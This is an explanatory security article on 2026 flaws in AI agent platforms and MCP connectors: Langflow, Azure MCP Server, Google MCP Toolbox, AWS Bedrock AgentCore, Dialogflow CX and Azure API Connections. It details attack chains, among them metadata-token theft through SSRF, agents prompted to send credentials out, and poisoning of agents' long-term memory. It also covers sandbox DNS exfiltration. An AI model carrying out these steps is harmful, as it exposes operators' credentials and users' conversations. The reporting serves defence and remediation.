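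The other critical flaw, CVE-2026-110186, lets an attacker run code on the server. In its bulletin, IBM describes one flaw as "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration", which fits this one. Langflow can act as an MCP server and offer its workflows to other applications as tools. Enumeration is the ordinary request for a list of those tools. IBM does not explain how this request leads to running code.

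Both flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and have a score of 9.8. The same bulletin covers two other flaws that require an account. One lets a user with few permissions get Langflow's built-in assistant to produce or submit code that runs system commands, and the other exposes credentials.

### Whether an attacker needs both flaws

According to Trent, an attacker can chain the two critical flaws by first getting a superuser session from the automatic login, then using Langflow's MCP functions to create a workflow containing Python code, which the server runs. This is plausible because Langflow workflows can contain custom code and a superuser may edit them.

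IBM's ratings do not support the idea that attackers must chain the flaws. According to The Hacker News, IBM rates each one separately as exploitable without an account. If CVE-2026-110186 worked only after a login, IBM would probably have said so, as it did in July for an earlier flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) reproduces IBM's description of that earlier flaw, which let "any authenticated user" run code. According to an automated summary on Intruder's site, attackers could combine it with the automatic login, and the combination received its own CVE number.

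| Langflow finding | How the attacker gets in | What runs the code | Are both steps needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OX Security, April 2026 | Token from the automatic login | Command in a local MCP server's settings | Yes, where the attacker has no account |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Token from the automatic login (CVE-2026-9103) | A function that checks Python code by running it (CVE-2026-8481) | Yes, where the attacker has no account |
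| IBM, October 2026 | Authentication bypass (CVE-2026-93680) | A flaw that attackers can exploit through MCP tool listing (CVE-2026-110186) | Not according to IBM's ratings |

Automatic login leaves some doubt about whether CVE-2026-110186 requires a session. With that default setting on, every visitor becomes a superuser, so anyone can exploit a flaw that formally requires a session. IBM may have rated the flaw with the default in mind, and it does not say in the bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable.

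Metasploit, a widely used collection of security testing tools, has a module for CVE-2026-93680 that connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the available tools. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on, so it confirms the bypass only under that setting. The module runs no code on the server and therefore does not test the code-execution flaw.

Operators are safest assuming that either flaw alone is enough for an attack and that turning off automatic login does not fully fix the problem. IBM offers no workaround. The only fix is version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, which also turns off automatic login by default. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day but still has both flaws, so teams that updated to the newest release in the older series remained vulnerable. Delaying the fix is risky because attackers had already exploited other Langflow flaws.

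The upgrade can lock people out. Before upgrading, operators who relied on the automatic login must prepare the existing account for a password, and should back up the database, secret key and uploaded files. If they can't sign in afterwards, they should follow Langflow's recovery steps rather than delete and reinstall the software, which can permanently destroy their workflows.

### Which credentials the attacker finds

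Agent platforms are attractive targets because they connect to many other systems. According to Trent, a Langflow server commonly holds keys for language models, credentials for tools and connections to internal systems. Some are cloud credentials in the narrow sense, such as a key for a model or database that the organisation runs in Azure or AWS. Others give access to outside services, through which the victim can lose money or data without the attacker reaching the cloud account.

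An attacker who can run code on the server can get stored API keys in several ways, the simplest of which is to read them directly from the workflows. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34046* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user open other users' workflows, including API keys stored there as plain text. It affected servers with automatic login turned off, so even operators who had followed the security advice were exposed to leaks between colleagues. An attacker who controls the server doesn't need such a flaw, because the server process can already read every workflow.

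Encrypting stored keys does not stop an attacker who can run code inside the Langflow process, because Langflow has to decrypt a key before using it and the attacker's code can do the same. Encryption mainly protects the keys in a stolen copy of the database, and in some installations it did that poorly. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* says that when an operator's secret was shorter than 32 characters, Langflow generated the encryption key with a random-number function not designed for cryptography. The bulletin also mentions exposed environment values, which is where the Azure MCP Server kept its secret.

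The attacker can also use credentials that nobody stored in Langflow. On a cloud machine with its own identity, injected code can usually get a temporary token from the metadata service. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* warns of access to "data and secrets available to that process", which on such a machine usually include these tokens.

None of these disclosures shows an attacker taking control of a cloud tenant. OX uses "complete takeover" to mean takeover of the server. As with the Azure MCP Server, any further damage depends on the roles assigned to the stolen credentials.

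Upgrading does not stop an attacker from using a key they have already copied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises operators whose server was open to the internet to treat the stored keys for models and databases as stolen and replace them. The same should apply to secrets in the server's environment. Temporary tokens expire by themselves, but an attacker who used one to create a new cloud account or key would keep that access. Operators therefore also need to check the actions taken under the machine's identity while the server was exposed.

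## Connectors that fetch any address they are given

An attacker who runs code on a cloud machine can request the machine's credentials from the metadata service. Sometimes the attacker can get the same credentials without running code, by giving a connector the metadata service's address to fetch. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), and connectors are natural targets because many of them are built to fetch content from addresses they are given.

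### From a web address to a cloud token

Suppose a company runs a connector on a virtual machine in its cloud, and one of the connector's tools reads web pages. The theft takes five steps:

1. The attacker supplies a web address, either by calling the connector directly or by planting the address in a document that the model reads.
2. The connector requests the address from its own machine, which can reach internal systems that the attacker's computer can't.
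3. The address is that of the metadata service, which returns a temporary token for the connector identity.
4. The connector handles the token as if it were the text of a web page and returns it to the caller.
5. The attacker uses the token from another computer until it expires.

If the model made the call, the token ends up in the conversation, and the attacker still has to extract it, perhaps with a second planted instruction. An attacker who calls the connector directly gets the token immediately. No new program starts in either case, so security software that watches for unexpected programs would probably miss the theft.

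Researchers at the security company Tenable carried out such a theft before MCP existed. Their target was Azure Health Bot, a Microsoft platform on which healthcare organisations build virtual assistants. Its data connections fetch information from addresses that users supply. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024), the researchers supplied an address that answered with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different address. The service followed it to its own metadata service and obtained tokens for managing resources across tenants.

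### When the request yields no credentials

Cloud providers have made the third step harder. The metadata services of Azure and Google Cloud reject any request without a particular header (an extra line of information sent with a web request). The current version of the AWS service requires a session token, which the caller must first obtain with a different type of request. A tool that accepts only an address usually can't add the header or obtain the token. AWS also has an older version, IMDSv1, that requires neither, and the security blog Elusive Thoughts (2026) sensibly advises blocking it in every account that hosts MCP servers.

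These rules protect much less if the attacker controls more than the address. A general-purpose tool for calling web services may let the caller set headers and choose the type of request, which is enough to satisfy the rules. Code running on the machine can also get past them by adding the header itself.

To steal a token from the metadata service, the attacker also needs to see the response. Billieres's *MCP Security Research* describes a flaw in the official Python and TypeScript kits that doesn't allow this. When a client tries to connect, a malicious MCP server can require a login and give an address where the client should look up how to log in. The client fetches that address without checking where it leads, but the malicious server doesn't receive the reply. An attacker can't use this "blind" SSRF to steal the token, but can use it to trigger actions in internal systems that accept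 requests without a password.

An SSRF flaw in a connector doesn't always let an attacker steal credentials. The metadata service can't issue a token if the machine has no identity, and in other cases the vulnerable service can't reach the metadata service. Microsoft (2023) rated four SSRF flaws in Azure services as low risk because its investigation found that none of them gave access to metadata.

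### CVE-2026-26118 in the Azure MCP Server

The metadata service's rules don't help if the connector obtains its token properly and then sends it to the attacker. This seems to be the danger in CVE-2026-26118, the Azure MCP Server flaw that several websites confused with Simon's attack.

In its CVE entry, Microsoft says only that SSRF lets an attacker gain privileges, and doesn't mention tokens or running code. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting azure.mcp package* (2026) traces the flaw to a function named `GetAvailabilityStatusAsync`, which asks Azure whether a resource, such as a virtual machine, is available.

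Microsoft's *Availability Statuses*, which documents the Azure operation, shows the resource's identifier directly after the host name in the web address. The identifier is normally a path naming the subscription, the resource group and the resource. If the connector appends the caller's text to the host name without checking it, a malformed identifier could change which host the address points to. This explanation of the flaw is an inference from the address format, but it fits the published descriptions of the attack.

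Cisco Talos (2026), the network company's security research group, says an attacker could submit a malicious web address in place of a resource identifier, and the server would send a request there, "possibly" with its managed identity token. SecurityWeek (2026) quotes nearly identical wording. Both probably took it from Microsoft's advisory, which would make the token theft Microsoft's own assessment rather than an outside guess. The theft is also technically plausible because the server has to attach a token to its calls to Azure.

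Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) goes further, treating the leak as certain and referring to public exploits on GitHub. Microsoft rated exploit code "unproven" and exploitation "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26118* (2026). Microsoft may have set those ratings before any exploit appeared, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict, but Blueinfy doesn't identify a working exploit.

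Cisco Talos notes that a stolen token carries only the identity's own permissions, but those could go far beyond checking a machine's health. The request goes to Azure's general management interface, where a token normally works for every operation the identity's roles allow. If the identity has the Contributor role, a thief could use a token meant for a health check to delete the machine.

Snyk lists version 2.0.0-beta.16 as fixed, but Microsoft lists it as vulnerable, so teams should replace it. The stable 2.0 release is a better choice than a later beta because Microsoft added SSRF protection and destination address checks across all the Azure services it covers. This suggests Microsoft didn't think the problem was confined to one function.

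### JPMorgan's two tools

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found the same type of flaw in connectors from very different organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five of them had fixed it by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's own CVE entry confirms its case and credits Mohiuddin. Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account for most details of the other cases.

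JPMorgan's case shows that even a team that knows about the danger can make this error. The bank had published an MCP server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against an allowlist, a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. An attacker could bypass the allowlist by using the second tool.

The bank had adapted this server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw didn't come with the borrowed code. Most likely, developers put the check inside one tool instead of in the code that sends requests for both. With that design, someone has to remember to write a check for every new tool. JPMorgan's security team confirmed the finding, which Mohiuddin rates as medium severity, and deployed a fix.

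An attacker can also choose the destination through a setting or a request header, so a reviewer who checks only the arguments named "URL" would miss such flaws. Weaviate's fix restricts the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts. In mcp-atlassian, a popular open-source connector for Jira and Confluence, Pluto Security found that a request header influenced where the server sent its requests. The connector also wrote files without restricting where they were saved. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* uses this case to illustrate how a mishandled address in an MCP server can lead to code execution on a developer's laptop or access to a cloud account.

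### Why checking the text of the address is not enough

A developer might first try rejecting any address that names the metadata service or an internal machine, but attackers have two well-known ways around this check.

One way to bypass a connector's address check is a redirect. The connector approves a public address and sends a request there, and the server redirects it to an internal address. Many programs follow redirects automatically, so the connector makes the second request without repeating the check.

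The other is DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates names into IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. An attacker who owns a domain name can change which IP address it translates to at any moment. When the connector looks up the name to check it, the attacker's server returns a harmless public IP address. When the connector looks it up again to connect, the server returns an internal one. The text of the address is the same both times, so inspecting it cannot detect the change.

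Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which can also connect agents to web services, was vulnerable to the first method. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the entry Google supplied for CVE-2026-14540, covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The Toolbox did some basic cleaning of callers' input, but an attacker, or a prompt containing malicious data, could still supply a crafted part of the URL path that made the web service redirect the request. The Toolbox would follow the redirect to any address because it didn't limit redirects or check the IP address it was about to contact.

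According to Stanciuc, Google's repair also protects the Toolbox from DNS rebinding, and it introduces two lists, one of IP ranges the Toolbox may contact and one of ranges it may not. The Toolbox can therefore check the IP address it will connect to instead of the hostname in the URL. With both lists, a company can let its connector reach some internal services, which a ban on all internal addresses would prevent.

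The timing of the check matters as much as what it covers. If a connector checks an IP address and then lets its networking library look up the name again, it is still vulnerable to DNS rebinding. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) calls for checking the IP address at the moment of connection. It also recommends not following redirects by default, and repeating the check for each one that the server does follow. This advice is sound, although the document was an individual's proposal to the internet's main standards body and expired on 3 December without becoming a standard.

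Even developers who know they need such a check can get it wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes SSRF in mcp-fetch-server, another open-source connector. The flaw is in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, whose names suggest the developer tried to check both the URL and the IP address it resolves to. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

That flaw has a score of 9.2, against 8.0 for Google's, but the higher score doesn't mean that the connector is more dangerous. It includes the possibility that an attacker could read data from other systems, while Google's score covers only harm to the Toolbox itself. This is odd, because the description of Google's flaw includes unauthorised requests to internal systems, so the lower score is little reassurance for a team that uses the Toolbox.

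### Whether the design of connectors causes the error

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. After the five fixes, he wrote that his argument was no longer a guess.

The prediction came true, but it would have come true anyway because SSRF is common in web software. heise online's *Microsoft patches vulnerability with highest risk rating in Entra ID* reports that in 2026 Microsoft fixed an SSRF flaw in Entra ID with the maximum score of 10.0. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes another in a toolkit for adding AI features to websites. The toolkit's chat components fetched files from any address that the user's browser supplied, and the flaw did not involve MCP. Akamai found database injection and missing authentication among the flaws in three MCP servers, which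 suggests that their developers make other common web programming mistakes too.

Five fixes aren't enough to decide between the two explanations, because a researcher who looks for a common flaw in enough programs will find it in several. A better test would compare connectors with other web software that fetches addresses for its users. CloudSEK reports that BlueRock Security found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable, but even a rate that high is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

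The structural argument still has some merit. Web developers have learned to distrust what users type into a form, but the arguments passed to a connector usually come from a model, which can seem like part of the developer's own system. Syed's draft likewise argues that servers rely on their callers to vet those arguments, even though prompt injection lets outsiders influence them.

Microsoft's connector for its Learn documentation is one example. The description of its page-fetching tool told models that the address had to be on microsoft.com, but Tenable (2025) found that the server didn't enforce this. Anyone could call the tool without logging in and have it fetch a page from another site. A model that followed the description would only request microsoft.com addresses, so ordinary testing with an agent might never reveal the missing check. This mistake is easier to make in a connector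 than in a web form, where nobody would expect written instructions to keep attackers out. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

JPMorgan's case fits the simpler explanation better, because its developers had written the right check for one tool and left it out of another, a mistake that could happen in any web program.

Syed's draft also blames the MCP specification for having no binding security requirements, which is an overstatement because the specification requires servers to validate tool inputs. But that general requirement doesn't tell developers to check the IP address at the moment of connection, and more specific guidance might have prevented some of these flaws.

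Whichever explanation is right, the affected connectors don't share a component that one update could repair, so each team has to find and fix its own version of the error. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal government MCP servers, including one that handles veterans' claims, still had open findings.

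## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google Dialogflow CX: from one agent to the others

A token stolen from a connector normally grants the permissions of one connector identity. Managed agent platforms run many of a customer's agents, so the damage also depends on how well the platform separates them. Researchers described two failures of that separation in 2026. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, every agent had its own small virtual machine, but a default role let each agent reach the others. On Google's Dialogflow CX, the agents in a project shared the environment that ran their code.

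### The parts of AgentCore

AgentCore is the AWS platform for running agents without managing servers. A developer packages an agent's code as a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs) or a ZIP file, and the Runtime runs it. The Code Interpreter is a separate sandbox where the agent can run code the model has just written. Memory stores conversations and longer-lived notes. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes two more parts: a browser that agents can control, and the Harness, a ready-made agent built on the Runtime.

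The Runtime and the Harness require an execution role, which is their identity in AWS, but developers can create a Code Interpreter or a browser without one. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a Code Interpreter's role is separate from the agent's. Code that an agent sends to the interpreter runs with the interpreter's permissions, so an agent with few permissions can gain more by calling an interpreter that has many.

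The researchers studied agents running in Firecracker microVMs, small virtual machines that keep workloads apart. (AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also mention a newer option that runs agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account.) Each microVM has its own metadata service, as AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, so any code running inside it can request the role's credentials.

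### From a chat message to an agent's credentials

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed an attack on this arrangement on 8 October 2026. The disclosure coincided with a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). Zenity's report is titled *AgentCorruption: How a Single Prompt Collapsed the Entire Cloud Security Model*.

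In KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026), researchers built a simple agent with Strands, AWS's open-source kit for writing agents, and gave it the kit's standard tool for web requests. They asked the agent in the chat to fetch the contents of the metadata service and send them to a server the researchers controlled, and it did. An agent with a tool for running shell commands did the same. The credentials from the metadata service worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could continue from their own computer.

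The attacker first uses the model to carry out server-side request forgery. This requires no AWS account, only a public agent that has a suitable tool and will follow the attacker's request.

Zenity's claim that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level" is too broad. Zenity reasons that anything that can send traffic out of the microVM can reach the metadata service, but a tool that looks up orders at one fixed address doesn't let the model choose that destination. The researchers also attacked an agent they had built, so the experiment shows that the platform allowed the theft, but not how many companies' public agents would have complied.

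### What the default role allowed

With a narrow role, the damage would have stopped at the agent that the researchers had tricked. But the default execution role covered AgentCore resources throughout the same account and region (a region is one of the geographical areas into which AWS divides its services). KIberblick lists the permissions that Zenity used:

| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
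|---|---|
| List log groups | Found the region's agents and the identifiers of their memories |
| Read every container repository | Downloaded the agents' images, including source code |
| Invoke any agent | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and events in memory | Read private conversations |
| Create and delete events in memory | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
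| Retrieve secrets and stored API keys | Obtained keys and login secrets for connected services |

Several of these permissions are more dangerous together. An attacker who can read memories still needs their identifiers, which the log permission provided. Source code can show which internal agent is worth calling and what kind of request it accepts.

Writing to memory had the longest-lasting effect. The researchers added instructions to other agents' long-term memory, so that each agent would fetch a page controlled by the attacker before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expire after some hours, but the memory entries remain. An attacker could change the instructions at any time by editing the page, without accessing AWS again. Users would see nothing unusual, because they would still be talking to their company's own agent.

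Revoking the credentials alone would therefore leave the attacker in control of those agents. The operator also has to inspect the memories and replace any API keys the role could read.

### The starter toolkit's permissions

Unit 42's Ori Hadad had described much of this six months earlier. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, he published his findings on 8 April. The findings concern the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that deploys an agent and creates the resources it needs, including its execution role.

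The toolkit wrote wildcards into that role. A wildcard is a symbol that matches every resource of a type, so a permission meant for the agent's own memory applied to every memory in the account. Unit 42 named the result "Agent God Mode".

Hadad started from an agent that an attacker already controlled. The agent's role allowed it to download the container image of any other agent, and the image Hadad examined contained a file with the identifier of that agent's memory. These identifiers are hard to guess, which had been the main obstacle to reading another agent's conversations. With the identifier, an attacker could copy or change the target's conversation history.

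According to Hadad's report, the damage could also extend beyond the agents' own data. The role could read every container repository, including those of programs unrelated to AgentCore. It could also run code in every Code Interpreter in the account, some of which might have much wider permissions than the agent.

Zenity's main addition was to show how a stranger could take the first agent's credentials through a chat. The roles in the two reports overlap so much that they may come from the same template, although Unit 42 describes permissions across the account and Zenity across one region. The weakness is easy enough to reproduce that Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* offers it as an attack for companies to rehearse.

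### One permission that exposes a role's credentials

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, examined a different attacker, one who already has some access to the company's AWS account, such as an employee or a thief with an employee's credentials. A permission named `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` lets its holder run shell commands as root, the most powerful user, inside a running agent's microVM. The holder can use these commands to request the role's credentials from the metadata service.

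The command runs beside the agent and never passes through the model, so it bypasses guardrails, the filters that companies put around a model to block harmful requests.

A company may grant this permission without noticing. BeyondTrust found that it is part of `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`, a ready-made AWS policy that AWS instructs customers to attach to the role for people who use the AgentCore console. An employee who manages agents through the console can therefore use the permissions of every agent that accepts such commands. Agents that identify callers by a signed web token instead of their AWS permissions reject these commands.

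Attackers can steal credentials in a similar way through the Code Interpreter, because it is built to run submitted code. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* independently documents this and notes that identities other than agents can call an interpreter directly. BeyondTrust also obtained credentials through the browser by altering its requests so that the metadata service would accept them. These attacks yield no credentials if the Code Interpreter or browser has no role attached.

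An attacker with permission to create agents and assign roles to them can create an agent with the most powerful role that AgentCore is allowed to use, instead of taking whatever role an existing agent has. This takes several permissions, which an ordinary user is less likely to have.

BeyondTrust concludes that a thief can do only what the stolen role already allows. The finding is serious if agents have wider permissions than the people who manage them, and otherwise harmless.

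The attack is also easy to miss in the logs. By default, AWS's audit log records the creation of AgentCore resources but not the calls that extract credentials. Customers can turn on logging for those calls, but the entries leave out the command. AWS automatically creates a separate log that contains the commands for the Runtime and the Harness. Customers have to set up such a log themselves for a Code Interpreter, and no log records what happens inside a browser session.

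In an earlier BeyondTrust report on AgentCore, researcher Kinnaird McQuade found that the Code Interpreter's sandbox mode, which AWS described as complete isolation, still allowed DNS lookups. McQuade hid data in the lookups and used them to control the sandbox from outside. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, AWS decided against a fix and changed its description of the mode instead. A company might have given a sandboxed interpreter a powerful role on the mistaken assumption that nothing could get out.

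### Package names that ran commands

Two flaws that BeyondTrust described in September 2026 were in AgentCore's Python SDK. They were ordinary programming errors, and AWS treated them as such. The SDK's `install_packages()` function adds Python packages to a Code Interpreter session by putting the package names into a shell command.

Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found that an attacker could use a crafted package name to add a command of their choice. The SDK rejected names containing any of five dangerous characters, but the list missed another character that also separates commands (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took*). In April, AWS replaced the list with a rule defining valid names. The rule was too loose about the optional part of a package name that requests extra features, and Garcia used that part to run commands again.

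The second repair, in July, was better because it dealt with the cause. The SDK now quotes each name so that the shell treats it as text, and it also has a stricter rule for names. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a variant of the first flaw in which the "name" was really an option for the package installer, which could make it download packages from an attacker's server. Quoting doesn't prevent this, because the installer still treats the quoted text as an option, but a strict rule for names does.

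AWS announced the first flaw on 17 June, said version 1.6.1 fixed it, and recommended upgrading to the latest version. Version 1.6.1 still had the second flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), published on 23 July, names 1.18.1 as the version that fixes it, so a team that upgraded to 1.6.1 after the first bulletin has to upgrade again.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) gives three conditions for credential theft. The SDK must be a vulnerable version, text an attacker can influence must reach the installation function, and the Code Interpreter must have an execution role. The text could come from a user, a document the agent reads, or the list of required packages in an untrusted code repository. The attacker's commands stayed inside the sandbox.

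The two flaws matter less for an agent that already runs whatever code its model writes, because an attacker who can steer the model could have it write code that requests the credentials. The flaws are most dangerous in applications that let outsiders choose packages but not code, since their developers had reason to think a package name was harmless. AWS scored both flaws at 7.3 under the older version of the severity scale and 8.4 under the newer one.

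### What AWS changed after Zenity's reports

According to Zenity's timeline, which KIberblick reproduces, Zenity told AWS about the access to the metadata service on 25 December 2025 and about the broad default role on 12 January 2026.

AWS first changed the metadata service. From 14 February, newly deployed agents used only version 2, which requires a session token. This blocks tools that can only fetch an address, but not shell tools or web tools that let the model control the whole request. BeyondTrust's commands obtained credentials under version 2, and its sample log entry is dated 26 May, more than three months after the change.

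Agents deployed before February may still accept the older requests. Operators can check this by looking at the setting, documented in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that makes an agent's microVM accept only version 2 requests.

AWS took much longer to restrict the default role. It told Zenity on 25 February that it was working on the underlying cause, then closed the report about the metadata service on 12 April as "informative". The role was still unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. On 29 September, Zenity found that the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's Secrets Manager, and that other permissions were narrower.

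That was 278 days after Zenity's first report, which covered the metadata access. Zenity reported the role 18 days later, and AWS could have changed it at any time after the check in June, so the repair took between 161 and 260 days from the report of the role. Unit 42 had reported the starter toolkit's wildcards to AWS earlier, on 17 November 2025.

A safer default probably doesn't fix existing roles, because execution roles belong to the customer's account and AWS would risk breaking working agents by rewriting them. Anyone who deployed an agent with an automatic role before the end of September should compare the role's permissions with the list above.

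AWS doesn't consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability. A spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research describes "expected and documented behavior". That is a fair answer for the metadata service, since an agent needs a source of credentials, AWS documents this one, and ordinary virtual machines on AWS have worked in much the same way for years. But strangers can now give instructions to the program on the machine, which is a good reason to limit its role's permissions.

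The answer is much weaker for the role, because documenting a permission doesn't show that an agent needs to read other agents' private conversations. AWS has since removed the permission, evidently because agents didn't need it.

### Who is responsible for a safe default

Cloud providers generally secure the platform and leave customers to set permissions on it. AWS applied this division to the starter toolkit. It told Unit 42 that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to the documentation that they are for development and testing. Customers could supply their own role instead, as AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains. The automatic role is also optional in the AgentCore console.

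There is also a practical argument for broad defaults, because some companies build systems in which agents call one another. A role limited to a single agent would break these systems until somebody added the missing permission, and a developer trying out a new platform might give up before then.

AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit* criticises AWS for responding to unsafe permissions with a note in the documentation. The criticism is fair because people choose automatic roles to avoid writing permissions themselves, so they are the customers least likely to rewrite them before going live. AWS also added the warning only after Unit 42's report, too late for anyone who had already deployed an agent and had no reason to reread the instructions.

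It is reasonable to divide responsibility for an agent's permissions according to what AWS and the customer each know. The toolkit creates the agent's memory and image repository along with the agent, so it can limit the role to those resources without the customer's input. But AWS can't know whether an invoice agent needs a particular storage bucket or should be able to call the agent that handles refunds. The customer has to decide that, and is responsible if the permissions are too broad. BeyondTrust notes that customers often add permissions to the automatically created roles, and anyone who steals a role's credentials gets those permissions too.

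By this standard, the wildcards were AWS's mistake. A role that is too broad is also harder to notice than one that is too narrow, which makes a call fail during testing, so the developer fixes it. With a broad role everything works, and nobody has a reason to look at the permissions until an attacker uses them.

### Dialogflow CX and its shared environment

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. The flaw let someone who could edit one chatbot take over others in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources and permissions. Even a perfectly written role would not have prevented it.

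In Dialogflow CX, a Playbook sets out how a conversation should proceed. Developers can add pieces of Python to it, called Code Blocks, that process a user's answer or call another system. Google ran Code Blocks on Cloud Run, its container service, where all the agents in a project that used them shared one environment. Google managed this environment, so customers could not inspect or change it.

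The attacker needed the permission `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, which an administrator can grant for a single agent. Varonis's attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker adds a Code Block to the one agent they may edit. Running Python at this point is a normal feature.
2. The code downloads an altered copy of the file that runs every agent's Code Blocks, and overwrites the original with it. This works because the environment has internet access and lets the code change system files.
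3. From then on, messages to other agents that use Code Blocks also pass through the attacker's file. It can copy the conversation, including its history, and write replies that seem to come from the agent.
4. The attacker restores the original Code Block, so the console looks normal again while the altered file stays in place.

The altered file could, for example, prompt users to sign in again and collect their passwords. Customers had almost no way of noticing, because Google's logs didn't record the overwritten file or the attacker's code. The altered file would presumably have disappeared when Google replaced the container, though Varonis doesn't discuss this limit. An attacker who still had the edit permission could then have repeated the attack.

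Varonis also found that the environment was outside VPC Service Controls, a Google feature for keeping data inside a protected group of resources. A company that applied these controls to its agent could still have had conversations stolen through a Code Block.

This attack required much more initial access than AgentCorruption. A member of the public chatting with the bot could not have carried it out. The attacker had to be an employee or contractor with editing rights to one agent, or someone who had stolen their login. Those rights already allowed them to read and manipulate that agent's conversations. The flaw was that the same permission also gave them access to the other agents' conversations.

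The remedies also differed. AgentCore customers could have replaced the default role themselves, without waiting for AWS. Dialogflow customers could restrict a developer to one agent, but that was the most the permission system allowed, and it did not protect the other agents. Putting each agent in its own project would have separated them, but customers had little reason to do this when the permission already appeared to keep them separate.

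Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the company knew of no compromised customers and that "no customer action is required". Varonis, however, writes that it and Google recommend checking past Playbook changes for anything suspicious. Customers don't have to install anything, but the fix doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw before June. Varonis suggests looking for updates made at unusual times or by people who rarely make them, and for failed requests whose error messages contain traces of an attacker's code.

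### How far these attacks reach into the cloud account

The default role gave an attacker control over the AgentCore agents in one region of one AWS account, together with their data and some of their secrets. It didn't give control of the whole account, so Zenity's title overstates the problem when it refers to the collapse of "the entire cloud security model". None of the permissions that Zenity used would let an attacker create an administrator, shut down virtual machines or delete a company's databases. Control of the agents is still serious for a company whose agents handle medical or financial conversations.

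An attacker could get further with a role that allowed more, even if it wasn't the first agent's own. The default role could invoke other agents, and the toolkit's role could also run code in other Code Interpreters, each with its own permissions. Suppose a public chatbot has only the toolkit's permissions, but a data team in the same account has given its Code Interpreter an administrator role. An attacker who stole the chatbot's credentials could run code in that interpreter and take the administrator role's credentials. To find out how much an attacker could reach through an agent, a security team therefore has to check the role used by everything the agent can call.

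Stolen secrets can also extend the damage. Source code from an unrelated program's image, for example, might contain a password for a database.

In Dialogflow CX, the attacker gained control of conversations but few permissions in the customer's cloud. Varonis obtained a token from the shared environment's metadata service, but it belonged to a Google-managed service account with few privileges and gave no control over the customer's project. Varonis warns that the token could have led into Google's own project if Google had given that account more permissions. The more immediate danger was to the chatbots' users, who might have typed a password or card number into a conversation that an attacker was reading.

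## Azure API Connections: from one customer to another

In Azure API Connections, an attacker could use logins that other companies had stored, whereas the attacker in Dialogflow CX could take over other chatbots only within one customer's project. Haakon Wik Gulbrandsrud, a researcher at Binary Security, reported the first such Azure flaw to Microsoft in April 2025 and described several more in October 2026. The flaws gave access to the services behind the stored logins, such as databases and password stores, but did not let an attacker run code on a host.

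### A normal call through the gateway

An API Connection is an Azure resource that holds a login to another system, such as an Azure SQL database, a Key Vault (Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys) or an outside service like Slack, Jira or Salesforce. Azure Logic Apps uses these connections to carry out workflow steps. According to Vectra AI's *Azure’s Hidden Operators*, Azure often creates a connection automatically when a developer adds a step. The developer signs in or enters a key once, and the workflow can reuse that login.

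The workflow never handles the stored login. It calls a gateway that Microsoft runs for many customers at once, using its API Management product. Gulbrandsrud (2026) traces a normal call from a diagram in Microsoft's documentation:

1. The workflow sends the gateway a request that names a connection and an action, along with a token that identifies the workflow.
2. The gateway checks that the action is valid for that type of connector.
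3. The gateway exchanges the workflow's token for the login stored in the connection.
4. The gateway uses the stored login to call the database or other service, and returns the result.

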